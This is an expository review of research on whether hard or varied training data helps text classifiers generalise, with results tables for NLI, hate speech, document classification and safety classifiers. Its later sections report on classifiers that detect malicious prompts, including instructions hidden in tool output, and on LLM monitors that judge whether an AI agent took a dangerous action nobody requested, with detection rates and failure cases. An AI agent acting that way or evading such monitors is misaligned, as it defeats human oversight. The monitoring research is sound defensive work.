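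Stacey and Rei (2023) later tested whether repeating misclassified examples helps on data from another source. In *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, they trained TinyBERT, a very small model, to reproduce the probabilities of a larger one. They compared ordinary training on SNLI with repeating the examples TinyBERT had misclassified, and with adding about 48,000 unlabelled sentence pairs that GPT-3 had written in the style of MNLI's genres. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test examples that a classifier can't solve from the hypothesis alone, and the two MNLI columns cover different genres.

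| Training | SNLI | SNLI-hard | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3 | 60.0 | 55.8 | 57.7 |
| With repeated errors | 80.3 | 65.9 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| With new genres | 80.5 | 60.3 | 57.2 | 59.9 |
| With both | 80.4 | 66.0 | 56.5 | 59.0 |

Repeating the errors raises accuracy by 6 points on difficult examples from the same source and lowers it by nearly 2 points on both parts of MNLI. The new genres have almost the opposite effect. At least for this small model, the hard examples made up for a weakness in SNLI, but the improvement didn't carry over to other kinds of text.

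### Ten thousand examples for GPT-4o-mini

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful trial of selection for NLI. It used language models, all since superseded, that outsiders can fine-tune only through the company's own service. Cartography is impossible on such a service because users can't inspect the model between passes over the training data. Each additional training example also costs money, so the researchers fixed the training set at 10,000 SNLI examples, which cost about $5 per run with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

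They first fine-tuned a model on 10,000 random examples and ran it on another 10,000. For each of the three labels, they used one of the rules to select up to 500 of the new examples, then swapped them for the same number of randomly chosen original examples with that label. This changed up to 15% of the training set but kept its size and label proportions the same. They then fine-tuned the original model again on the modified set. They repeated every condition with five random seeds, used the default settings, and didn't tune anything on the outside tests.

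There were 11 outside tests in two groups. The six hard ones, on which the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%, were:

- the three rounds of Adversarial NLI, whose writers had tried to fool a model
- WANLI, built to resemble difficult MNLI examples
- a set of implied entailments
- COPA-NLI, about causes and effects

The five easier ones were the two parts of MNLI, a fact-checking set, a science set, and a set of more explicit inferences.

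Ordinary fine-tuning had a large cost outside SNLI. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | SNLI | Hard outside tests | Easier outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, before fine-tuning | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini, after | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, before | 82.39 | 76.85 | 79.15 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, after | 92.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |

After fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rises by 7.5 points on SNLI and falls by 5.1 on the hard tests, so the gap between them grows from 20.3 points to 32.9. However, the model saw three worked examples and reasoned step by step before fine-tuning, and gave only a label afterwards. Some of the loss on the hard tests may come from skipping the reasoning. The scores before fine-tuning also come from a single run.

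Doubling the SNLI training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples didn't recover the lost accuracy. GPT-4o-mini scored 59.57% on the hard tests and 79.18% on the easier ones, both slightly lower than with 10,000 examples. The choice of model matters far more. DeBERTa-large, a smaller model of the same general type as BERT, scored 93.13% on SNLI after training on all of its roughly 550,000 examples, but only 48.42% on the hard tests.

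The next table compares the selection rules for GPT-4o-mini. "Joined hypotheses" are new examples that combine three hypotheses written for the same premise. The combination counts as a contradiction if any part contradicts the premise.

| Replacement examples | SNLI | Hard outside tests | Easier outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Random | 92.55 | 59.51 | 79.16 |
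| Misclassified | 92.32 | 59.39 | 78.62 |
| Rated difficult by GPT-4o-mini | 92.66 | 60.46 | 79.92 |
| Joined hypotheses | 92.56 | 60.77 | 78.93 |
| Uncertain (highest entropy) | 92.80 | 61.07 | 80.28 |

Uncertain examples raise the hard-test average by 1.45 points. The gap before and after is

without replacement: 92.47 − 59.62 = 32.85 points

with uncertain examples: 92.80 − 61.07 = 31.73 points

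The gap shrinks by only 1.1 points because SNLI accuracy rises too. All three averages are higher, so a developer would still want this change.

With five seeds, the gain on the hard tests wasn't statistically significant, so Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison with 20 seeds. There, the average rose from 59.57% to 60.51%, a smaller but significant gain of 0.94 points.

Most of the gain comes from one test, COPA-NLI. In the runs with 20 seeds, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on COPA-NLI and by an average of 0.2 points on the other five hard tests. COPA-NLI is unusual because its hypotheses compare how likely two explanations are. For example, one premise is that someone packed an item in bubble wrap, and the hypothesis is that the item being fragile is a more likely cause than the item being small. A model might get better at such comparisons without getting better at inference in general.

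Training on MNLI gave more encouraging results. Uncertain examples raised the hard-test average by 1.42 points, from 56.76% to 58.18%. Accuracy rose by about 2 points on each of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI and on the implied entailments, while none of the gain came from COPA-NLI. Accuracy on the easier tests didn't change. Together, the two experiments make a small benefit on difficult outside data fairly likely, but which tests improve seems to depend on the training set.

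### Hard examples and wrong labels

Using misclassified examples didn't help, even though they should be the hardest. To find out why, Stacey and colleagues inspected 50 examples from each set, rated their difficulty from 1 to 10, and checked their labels.

| Examples | Average difficulty | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI data | 3.84 | 4% |
| Rated difficult by GPT-4o-mini | 4.44 | 16% |
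| Uncertain | 5.26 | 24% |
| Misclassified | 5.92 | 54% |

One of the researchers disagreed with the recorded labels of more than half of the misclassified examples, but NLI labels are often debatable, so those labels are not necessarily wrong. The 24% and 54% figures are each based on only 50 examples and have margins of error of 12 to 14 points, but the difference between them is too large to be due to chance.

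Label errors are the obvious explanation for why misclassified examples did worse, since about a third of the selected examples were the same under both rules. There may also have been too few misclassified examples. A model with about 92% accuracy makes only around 800 errors in a pool of 10,000, which was probably not enough to fill the 1,500 places.

Removing mislabeled examples from the uncertain ones is also difficult. Stacey and colleagues tried keeping only those where the model's answer matched the recorded label, which should remove many of the mistakes. Accuracy on the hard tests fell back to 59.51%, about the same as without selection. They suggest that the remaining examples were less complex. A filter that relies on the model's own answers can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one the model hasn't learned yet, so it discards both.

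Replacing more examples didn't help on the hard tests. When the researchers raised the limit on replacements from 5% to 10% of the training set for each label, the average on these tests was 59.41%, and at 15% it was 60.21%. On the easier tests, the average rose from 80.28% at 5% to 81.11% at 10% and 81.31% at 15%.

### Simple and complex synthetic examples

Stacey and colleagues also filled the same places with examples written by a language model. GPT-4o-mini, before any fine-tuning, wrote premises in 51 settings, such as a poem, a book review, a legal contract or orders on a submarine. It then labelled each premise-hypothesis pair eight times, and the researchers kept only the pairs that got the same label every time.

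The premise is one sentence long in the simple version and four in the complex version, where the prompt asks for a hypothesis that depends on more than one of those sentences. For example, the hypothesis might contradict one sentence while mentioning something related to another. The researchers gave the simple examples an average difficulty rating of 3.40, which is lower than SNLI's, and the complex ones 4.52. They judged 4% of the labels to be wrong in the simple version and 12% in the complex version.

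| Model and replacement examples | Hard outside tests | Easier outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, none | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, simple | 58.81 | 83.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini, complex | 60.87 | 82.24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, none | 65.90 | 81.38 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, simple | 64.40 | 83.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, complex | 68.72 | 83.53 |
| Command R, none | 59.48 | 82.51 |
| Command R, simple | 56.45 | 83.64 |
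| Command R, complex | 58.24 | 83.78 |

Simple examples raised accuracy on the easier tests for all three models and lowered it on the hard ones. For GPT-4o-mini, the gain on the easier tests was 3.7 points, more than five times the gain from uncertain examples, even though the simple examples are less difficult than the ones they replaced. They add variety, because SNLI's premises are all photo captions and the synthetic ones come from dozens of settings. When the original training data was MNLI, which already has several genres, simple examples did not help on the easier tests.

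Accuracy on the hard tests falls most for implied entailments. In one example, neighbours whisper as Mrs Lopez drops an empty chip bag on her overgrown lawn, and the hypothesis is that they dislike how she neglects her property. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on implied entailments fell from 61.4% to 52.0% after training on simple examples, but didn't change after training on complex ones. Models trained mostly on literal entailments may learn to reject hypotheses that the text only implies.

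Training on complex examples raised GPT-4o-mini's and Gemini's scores on both groups of tests. For Command R, a Cohere model, it helped only on the easier tests and lowered the hard-test average by 1.2 points. Command R trained on examples written by GPT-4o-mini, while the other two models trained on their own. It is unclear whether this explains the difference. Without the label check, GPT-4o-mini's score on the hard tests after training on complex examples fell 2.3 points to 58.61%, below its score with no replacement.

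Even when fine-tuned on the complex examples, GPT-4o-mini still scores about 4 points lower on the hard tests than it did before fine-tuning, and Gemini scores 8 points lower. A developer who expects difficult texts from many sources might therefore do better to prompt the original model and let it reason.

### Does training transfer between difficulty levels?

Training on uncertain examples helped mainly on hard test sets, while training on simple ones helped mainly on easy test sets. Perhaps a model gets better at whatever level of difficulty it trains on. The most detailed experiments on this idea use question answering and reasoning problems rather than text classification.

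Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty with the method that testing agencies use for school exams. They collected the published answers of more than 4,000 language models to the questions in each of six datasets and fitted the formula

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − β_i))

where θ_j is the model's ability and β_i is the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question with a difficulty of 0, and a 12% chance on one with a difficulty of 3. This measure agrees poorly with human ones. For example, school grade level barely predicted which science questions the models found hard.

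The researchers sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one group at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, training on the easiest tenth helped on other easy questions but not on the harder half. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, training on the hardest tenth made models worse at easy questions than they were before fine-tuning.

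Some of the groups are small, with about 117 questions in one dataset and 76 in another, so individual results are noisy. The hardest group probably also has a higher-than-average rate of wrong recorded answers. But the overall pattern was similar across models from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Results may differ in other settings, and Kordi and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning in which training on the hardest examples worked better than training on the full set.

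Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about easy data. They tested models on hard questions only and calculated

(score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training)

If a model scores 50% without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, the easy questions produce 80% of the gain that the hard ones do. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, this share was between 70% and 100% on four datasets of science, mathematics and general knowledge questions. The researchers defined difficulty mainly by human standards, such as school grade or the number of reasoning steps. In most of these tests, "training" meant putting eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, and in the others it meant fitting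 the model to 160 examples. With so few examples, the theory of selection gives little reason to expect an advantage for hard ones.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Questions that are easy for people can be hard for models, so an "easy" set chosen by grade level contains a mixture of difficulties by Kordi and colleagues' measure. Hase and colleagues also found that transfer weakened as the gap in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade test questions recovered 74% of the benefit, while training on third-grade test questions recovered 57%.

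They also found that if a hard example costs twice as much as an easy one, spending the budget on easy examples usually gives higher accuracy, even on hard questions. The same was true when the easy and hard training sets were the same size but 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. In the SNLI samples that Stacey and colleagues inspected, 4% of the labels were wrong in the original data and 24% among the uncertain examples, a much larger difference.

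### Filtering out the easy examples or adding new ones

Stacey and colleagues changed at most 15% of the training set in their main comparison. A much more drastic approach is to remove nearly all the easy examples. The AFLite algorithm trains many simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset and removes the examples they usually label correctly when those examples are held out. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) used AFLite to cut SNLI to its hardest 10% and trained RoBERTa on what was left. They compared this with adding MNLI to the training data and with doubling SNLI by adding slightly reworded copies.

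Three of the ten outside scores come from HANS, the word-overlap test. The last two columns show the average of the HANS scores and the average of the other seven.

| Training data | SNLI | All ten outside scores | Three HANS scores | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.6 | 61.7 | 46.1 | 68.4 |
| SNLI and MNLI | 87.8 | 63.3 | 50.8 | 68.7 |
| SNLI and reworded copies | 87.2 | 63.1 | 50.7 | 68.5 |
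| Hardest 10% of SNLI | 62.6 | 65.8 | 59.6 | 68.4 |

Filtering gives the best average on outside tests, 4 points above training on ordinary SNLI. The gap between accuracy on SNLI and the outside average goes from 27.9 points to −3.2, mostly because accuracy on SNLI itself falls by 27 points. The whole outside gain comes from HANS, and the model does no better than before on the other seven scores. Filtering probably removes many of the examples that a classifier can solve by counting shared words, so the model stops relying on that shortcut. The other seven scores also come from tests of particular skills or of resistance to distraction and noise, so none of these results measure accuracy on ordinary text from a new source.

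Filtering substantially lowered accuracy in question answering, a different task from classification. Gokhale and colleagues trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on six outside datasets, where it gave the exact recorded answer 32.9% of the time. Training on only the 10% of questions that were hardest for a model to answer from the passage alone lowered this to 21.4%. Adding five other question-answering datasets instead raised it to 42.7%.

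Neither experiment included a comparison with a random 10% of the data, so the harm in question answering could come from having fewer questions rather than harder ones. Gokhale and colleagues made that comparison for images of handwritten digits. Models trained on random subsets were more accurate on outside images than models trained on filtered subsets of the same size.

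## What comparisons across existing datasets show

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote, edited or selected the hard examples themselves. Most developers instead train a classifier on somebody else's published dataset, then run it on text from their own platform. Studies that train on one existing dataset and test on another come closest to this situation, because different people collected the two datasets, from different sources and often under different labelling rules.

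The drawback of comparing existing datasets is that researchers haven't varied difficulty separately from other properties. A harder dataset may also be larger, cover more subjects or define its labels differently, and the model may have been pretrained on more text like one dataset than the other. If the classifier trained on the harder dataset does better on outside data, any of these differences could be the reason.

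### Hate speech from another dataset

Unlike the posts described earlier, which were written to fool a model or balanced across contexts, most hate speech data consists of ordinary posts that researchers found and labelled. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews eight studies that compared such datasets. Neural networks from before BERT lost about 30 points of macro F1 when tested on a new dataset, while BERT lost between 2 and 30. Part of the 30-point loss came from inflated in-distribution scores. Arango and colleagues (2020) found that some of the high scores of two leading systems came from mistakes, such as duplicating examples before separating the training data from the test data.

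The studies disagree about which training sets transfer best. Swamy and colleagues (2019) concluded that datasets with a larger share of abusive posts transfer better. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) found that the datasets with the fewest abusive posts transferred best, and credited those datasets' less biased sampling and high proportion of explicit abuse. Caselli and colleagues (2020) found that BERT did better on another dataset when trained on theirs than when trained on that dataset itself. They attributed this to careful annotation and a larger training set.

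In Wiegand and colleagues' study, the three datasets that did well were tested on one another, with F1 scores above 70. All three were full of explicit abuse, which is presumably easier to recognise than implied abuse, so the tests may simply have been easy. The result may therefore be weaker evidence against harder training data than it seems.

By contrast, harder training data seems to help in *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023), which introduced the GOTHate dataset. GOTHate's posts were collected by topic instead of by searching for hateful keywords, so obvious cues are less common. A simple classifier trained on GOTHate had an AUROC of 0.645 on HASOC19, a dataset that depends more on hashtags and explicit language. Training on HASOC19 and testing on GOTHate gave 0.512, barely better than guessing. However, these scores come from different test sets, and the second could be lower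 only because GOTHate is harder to classify.

Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, controlled for more of these differences. They built a separate training set of hate speech against each of ten groups, such as women, Muslims and Arabs, or Jews. They took each set's hateful posts equally from the same four datasets, so the platforms and labelling rules were much the same across sets. They also fixed the overall share of hateful posts at 30%. When a small BERT-style model was trained on hate against one group and tested on hate against another, its F1 often fell from over 70 to under 40.

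Classifiers transferred better between groups in the same demographic category, and particularly poorly from race or religion to gender and sexuality. Whether a group was socially dominant or marginalised mattered less. Many of the words most typical of hate against a group refer to stereotypes or historical events specific to that group, so a classifier is unlikely to learn them from posts about another group, however difficult those posts are. The training sets varied in size, from about 1,800 posts for Christians to 28,000 for women, which probably explains some of the differences.

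### Hate speech in fourteen languages

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested every version on all 14. Similarity between the languages predicted transfer best, with a correlation of 0.46. The difference in dataset size had a correlation of only −0.19, but the researchers had cut eight of the training sets to about 9,000 posts each to make the comparison fair. This left less variation in size to measure, so the weak correlation doesn't show that size is unimportant.

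Training set size may well matter in individual cases. On Persian posts, models trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better than the model trained on Persian. The Persian model had 2,060 training posts, while the other two had about 9,000 each.

Adding data from more languages didn't always help, though. Bokaei and colleagues also trained one model on all 14 datasets and others on groups of languages that had transferred well to one another. The table gives macro F1 for five of the languages.

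| Test language | Trained on that language | Trained on all 14 | Trained on its group |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96 | 98 | 97 |
| Spanish | 90 | 95 | 96 |
| Hindi | 85 | 73 | 90 |
| Persian | 80 | 64 | 83 |
| Malay | 78 | 62 | 80 |

Across all 14 languages, training on everything lowers the score by 3.4 points on average, and training on the group raises it by 2.9. Taking equal numbers of posts from every language didn't solve the problem, since Persian still lost 13 points. The gains from grouping are probably somewhat too high, because Bokaei and colleagues chose the groups by looking at scores from the same datasets. Still, the results suggest that varied training data helps when it includes something close to the test data, not simply because it is varied.

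### A larger and harder set of documents

In a comparison of two collections of scanned business documents, the harder dataset clearly transferred better. Both collections come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and most of the documents date from the 1950s to 2002. Tobacco-3482 has about 3,500 documents in 10 categories, and RVL-CDIP has more than 400,000 in 16. In *Exploring Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Text Classifiers Trained on Tobacco-3482 and RVL-CDIP*, Larson, Singh and colleagues (2021) trained a small BERT-style model on the text of each collection. They tested both models on documents from 2010 to 2021 that were unrelated to tobacco. The table gives accuracy in percent for three categories that the collections share.

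| Category | Tobacco-3482, own test | Tobacco-3482, new documents | RVL-CDIP, own test | RVL-CDIP, new documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumés | 100 | 44.3 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| News | 89.5 | 30.0 | 76.8 | 73.3 |
| Forms | 93.2 | 89.3 | 70.8 | 90.7 |

RVL-CDIP is harder in the sense that a model trained on it scores lower on its own test, but that model is far more accurate on new résumés and news articles. The news result rests on only 30 documents, but the difference (22 correct against 9) is too large to be luck. The two models are about equally accurate on new forms, and the RVL-CDIP model does better on these than on its own test. The new forms were probably easier to read because they were blank and their text came directly from digital files instead of error-prone scans.

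Larson and colleagues think size probably explains the better transfer, and I agree, since RVL-CDIP is more than 100 times larger than the other collection. But the experiment lacks the obvious control, a model trained on a random 3,500 documents from RVL-CDIP. If that model also did well on new résumés, the difficulty or variety of the documents would be a better explanation than their number.

Even the model trained on the large RVL-CDIP collection relied on a shortcut, the word "invoice". When the researchers deleted that word from 26 new invoices, the model's accuracy on them fell from 69.2% to 46.2%.

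### How losses vary by task and by model

Researchers can use benchmarks that cover many tasks to compare the effect of the training data with that of the pretrained model. *GLUE-X* takes the training sets of eight standard tasks and adds 15 outside test sets. Across 19 pretrained models, the average relative drop in performance on the outside test sets was about 20%, ranging from 16.3% for ELECTRA-large to 22.9% for the smallest GPT-2.

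Those two models had average outside scores of 74.6 and 61.2. This 13-point difference, with identical training data, is larger than most of the gains from harder data described so far. Model size explains only part of the difference. The T5 models had relative drops of 18.6%, 18.5% and 17.0% as they grew from 61 million to 738 million parameters, while ELECTRA-large, with only 334 million, had a smaller drop than any of them. How a model was pretrained seems to matter at least as much as its size.

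People also lose accuracy on the outside tests. Annotators in *GLUE-X* saw instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then labelled 1,000 texts from each outside dataset. Their accuracy fell by about 8% in relative terms, which suggests that some of the models' loss comes from harder texts or different labelling conventions. People averaged 84.1% on outside NLI data, compared with 77.6% for the best model, but on outside sentiment data the best model scored 94.7%, compared with 92.4% for people.

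Sentiment models did much worse on a second benchmark, BOSS. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) built it in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* by looking for outside datasets that differed from the training data and caused large drops in accuracy. They trained a T5 model on Amazon product reviews, where it scored 90.9%. Its accuracy was 75.2% on single sentences from film reviews, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, which includes sentences that people wrote to fool a model. Similarly, an NLI model that scored 89.4% on MNLI, its training dataset, got 63.3% on WANLI and 36.2% on Adversarial NLI, where guessing would give about 33%.

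The two benchmarks differ in how their outside tests were chosen, and neither is wrong. The same Amazon-trained model scored 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, slightly higher than on Amazon reviews, partly because the IMDb data has no neutral reviews to confuse with positive or negative ones. Similarity of content doesn't explain the results. The model does about twice as well on IMDb as on DynaSent, even though DynaSent is more similar to the Amazon reviews by Yuan and colleagues' measure, scoring 57 out of 100 to IMDb's 37. A statement such as "sentiment classifiers lose 5 points on new data" therefore means little unless it names the new data.

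Models that are more accurate on a standard test aren't always more accurate on a harder one. Yuan and colleagues varied model size and the amount of training, and found that as accuracy on MNLI rose, accuracy on Adversarial NLI first fell and then rose too. They suggest that weaker models improve on MNLI by learning shortcuts such as word overlap, while stronger ones learn more of the task itself.

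### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models do much better on some of the hardest outside tests. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a few worked examples instead of fine-tuning it. Its accuracy was 77.2% on DynaSent, 30 points above the fine-tuned T5 model, and 49.5% on Adversarial NLI, 13 points above. The smaller T5 model was still ahead by 21 points on MNLI and 14 on WANLI. GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have seen some of the test data in pretraining, which would explain part of its advantage on the outside tests. Stacey and colleagues found a similar pattern with later models in their selection experiments.

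Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models of up to 32 billion parameters on 128 natural language inference (NLI) examples and tested each on seven other datasets. The table shows the largest model from each of two families after training on SNLI. The tests had two labels, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | SNLI | MNLI | SciTail | Adversarial NLI | PAWS |
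|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 53.0 | 49.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98.0 | 84.1 | 60.7 | 65.4 | 69.6 |

OPT generalises better on SciTail, which uses science questions, but worse on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words, so testing on only one of them would be misleading. Boglioni and colleagues also took repeated measurements during training to see whether a model that does better than expected on one outside test, given its in-distribution accuracy, tends to do better than expected on another. The correlation was positive for some pairs of tests and negative for others, and its sign for the same pair could differ between models. It wasn't stronger in larger models.

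The strongest models of 2026 probably score higher on all these tests, but better pretraining has so far raised accuracy on outside data unevenly. Bokaei and colleagues repeated their hate speech experiments with small models from the Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 families and found the same groups of languages. Training on all 14 languages again lowered the scores for Persian, Hindi, Bengali and Malay, by 9 to 14 points.

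### Leaving out one dataset at a time

AI companies use classifiers to screen the requests people send to language models and what the models write and do. Developers often train these classifiers on a mixture of many public datasets, then test them on held-out examples from the same mixture. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin shows why this is misleading and uses a stricter method, leave-one-dataset-out testing.

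With K datasets, the developer trains K classifiers. Each one trains on every dataset except one, D_i, and then takes its test on D_i:

score_i = accuracy on D_i of the classifier trained on all the others

Fomin used 17 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. The classifiers were linear models that took as input a language model's internal activations while it processed a prompt. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier can often predict the label by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Another classifier identified the correct dataset 96.6% of the time. Recognising the dataset is therefore a shortcut that can raise a classifier's score on an ordinary held-out test.

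The fall in AUROC reported earlier, from 0.996 to 0.912, was for activations from Llama 3.1 8B. Across four language models, the gap between the ordinary test and the leave-one-out test ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. The gap also varied by dataset. When the classifier hadn't trained on the dataset being tested, accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.7% on one dataset and from 94.5% to 69.1% on another. For one dataset of malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools, the detection rate was 98.9% with Llama's activations and zero with a small Qwen model's.

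On datasets left out of training, the Llama-based classifier caught 69.7% of plainly harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts. A stricter threshold reduced false alarms to 3.7% but lowered detection to 64.7%. At the ordinary threshold, false alarm rates varied widely between datasets, with the classifier flagging 17.4% of harmless emails from the energy company Enron but only 0.4% of the questions in a general set of instructions.

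Fomin tried seven ways of closing the gap, including balancing the classes and giving some examples more weight. They changed the average result by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the information that best identified the dataset, apparently because some of that information also helped to identify attacks.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing is too easy when the held-out dataset shares a source or collection method with a training dataset, because the classifier can still learn its patterns from that training dataset. It also takes a lot of compute for large models, because the developer must train the model once for every dataset.

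### Monitors trained on one kind of harm

A language model can serve as a monitor that reads transcripts and answers a question about them, such as whether an AI agent did anything dangerous. Real examples of agents misbehaving are scarce, so it would be useful if training on a more common kind of harm carried over to detecting it. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested this with Qwen3 models.

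They trained a monitor to judge whether users in synthetic conversations wanted help with cyberattacks. They then tested how well it could judge from agent transcripts whether an AI agent had taken a dangerous action that nobody requested. Its score improved 75% as much as the score of a monitor trained directly on agent transcripts. Of the other training sets, the cyberattack conversations were the closest to the agent transcripts and transferred best.

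Adding cyber examples still helped when the monitor's training data already included some agent transcripts, even at 14 cyber examples per transcript. By contrast, adding unrelated datasets often hurt performance on hate speech in 14 languages. One possible reason for the difference is that each of the monitor's tasks came with its own written question, so the monitor didn't have to fit conflicting rules to a single label.

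After training on cyber harm, however, the monitor began to flag chemical harms and misinformation even when it was prompted to look only for cyberattacks. Further training on ordinary instructions largely corrected this but slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. Martin and Roger varied the subject of the training data, not its difficulty, so their result supports training on related material, whether or not it is hard.

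### Harmless requests that look harmful

Harmless requests can also be hard for a safety classifier. For example, "How do I kill a frozen program?" is innocent but contains an alarming word. A developer might add many such requests to the training data so that the classifier stops relying on that word.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares monitors that were all trained on harmful requests but differed in the harmless half of their training data. For that half, one monitor used versions of 450 ordinary requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Another used versions of 450 safe requests that contained a word associated with harm. A third used both sets.

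The monitor trained only on the difficult harmless requests gave 7% to 11% of ordinary harmless WildChat prompts a score close to 1, the highest possible. Avoiding those false alarms meant raising the alarm threshold to 0.9995, where the monitor caught only 40% of harmful requests and 18% of those from outside datasets.

When the training data included both ordinary and difficult harmless requests, the monitor's results matched those of the monitor trained on ordinary requests. The combined monitor's false-alarm rate was 6.8% on XSTest, a set of safe requests with alarming wording. Using 1,500 difficult requests instead of 450 did not improve the results further. The difficult examples therefore did harm when they replaced ordinary text but not when they were added to it. Similarly, mixing ordinary SNLI examples back in protected accuracy in the experiments with edits.

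The source of the harmless training prompts also mattered. In an earlier version of the experiment, these prompts came from another dataset, OpenAssistant, but the researchers still used WildChat prompts to set the alarm threshold. Every monitor's threshold rose above 0.99, and one monitor did worse than it had before this training.
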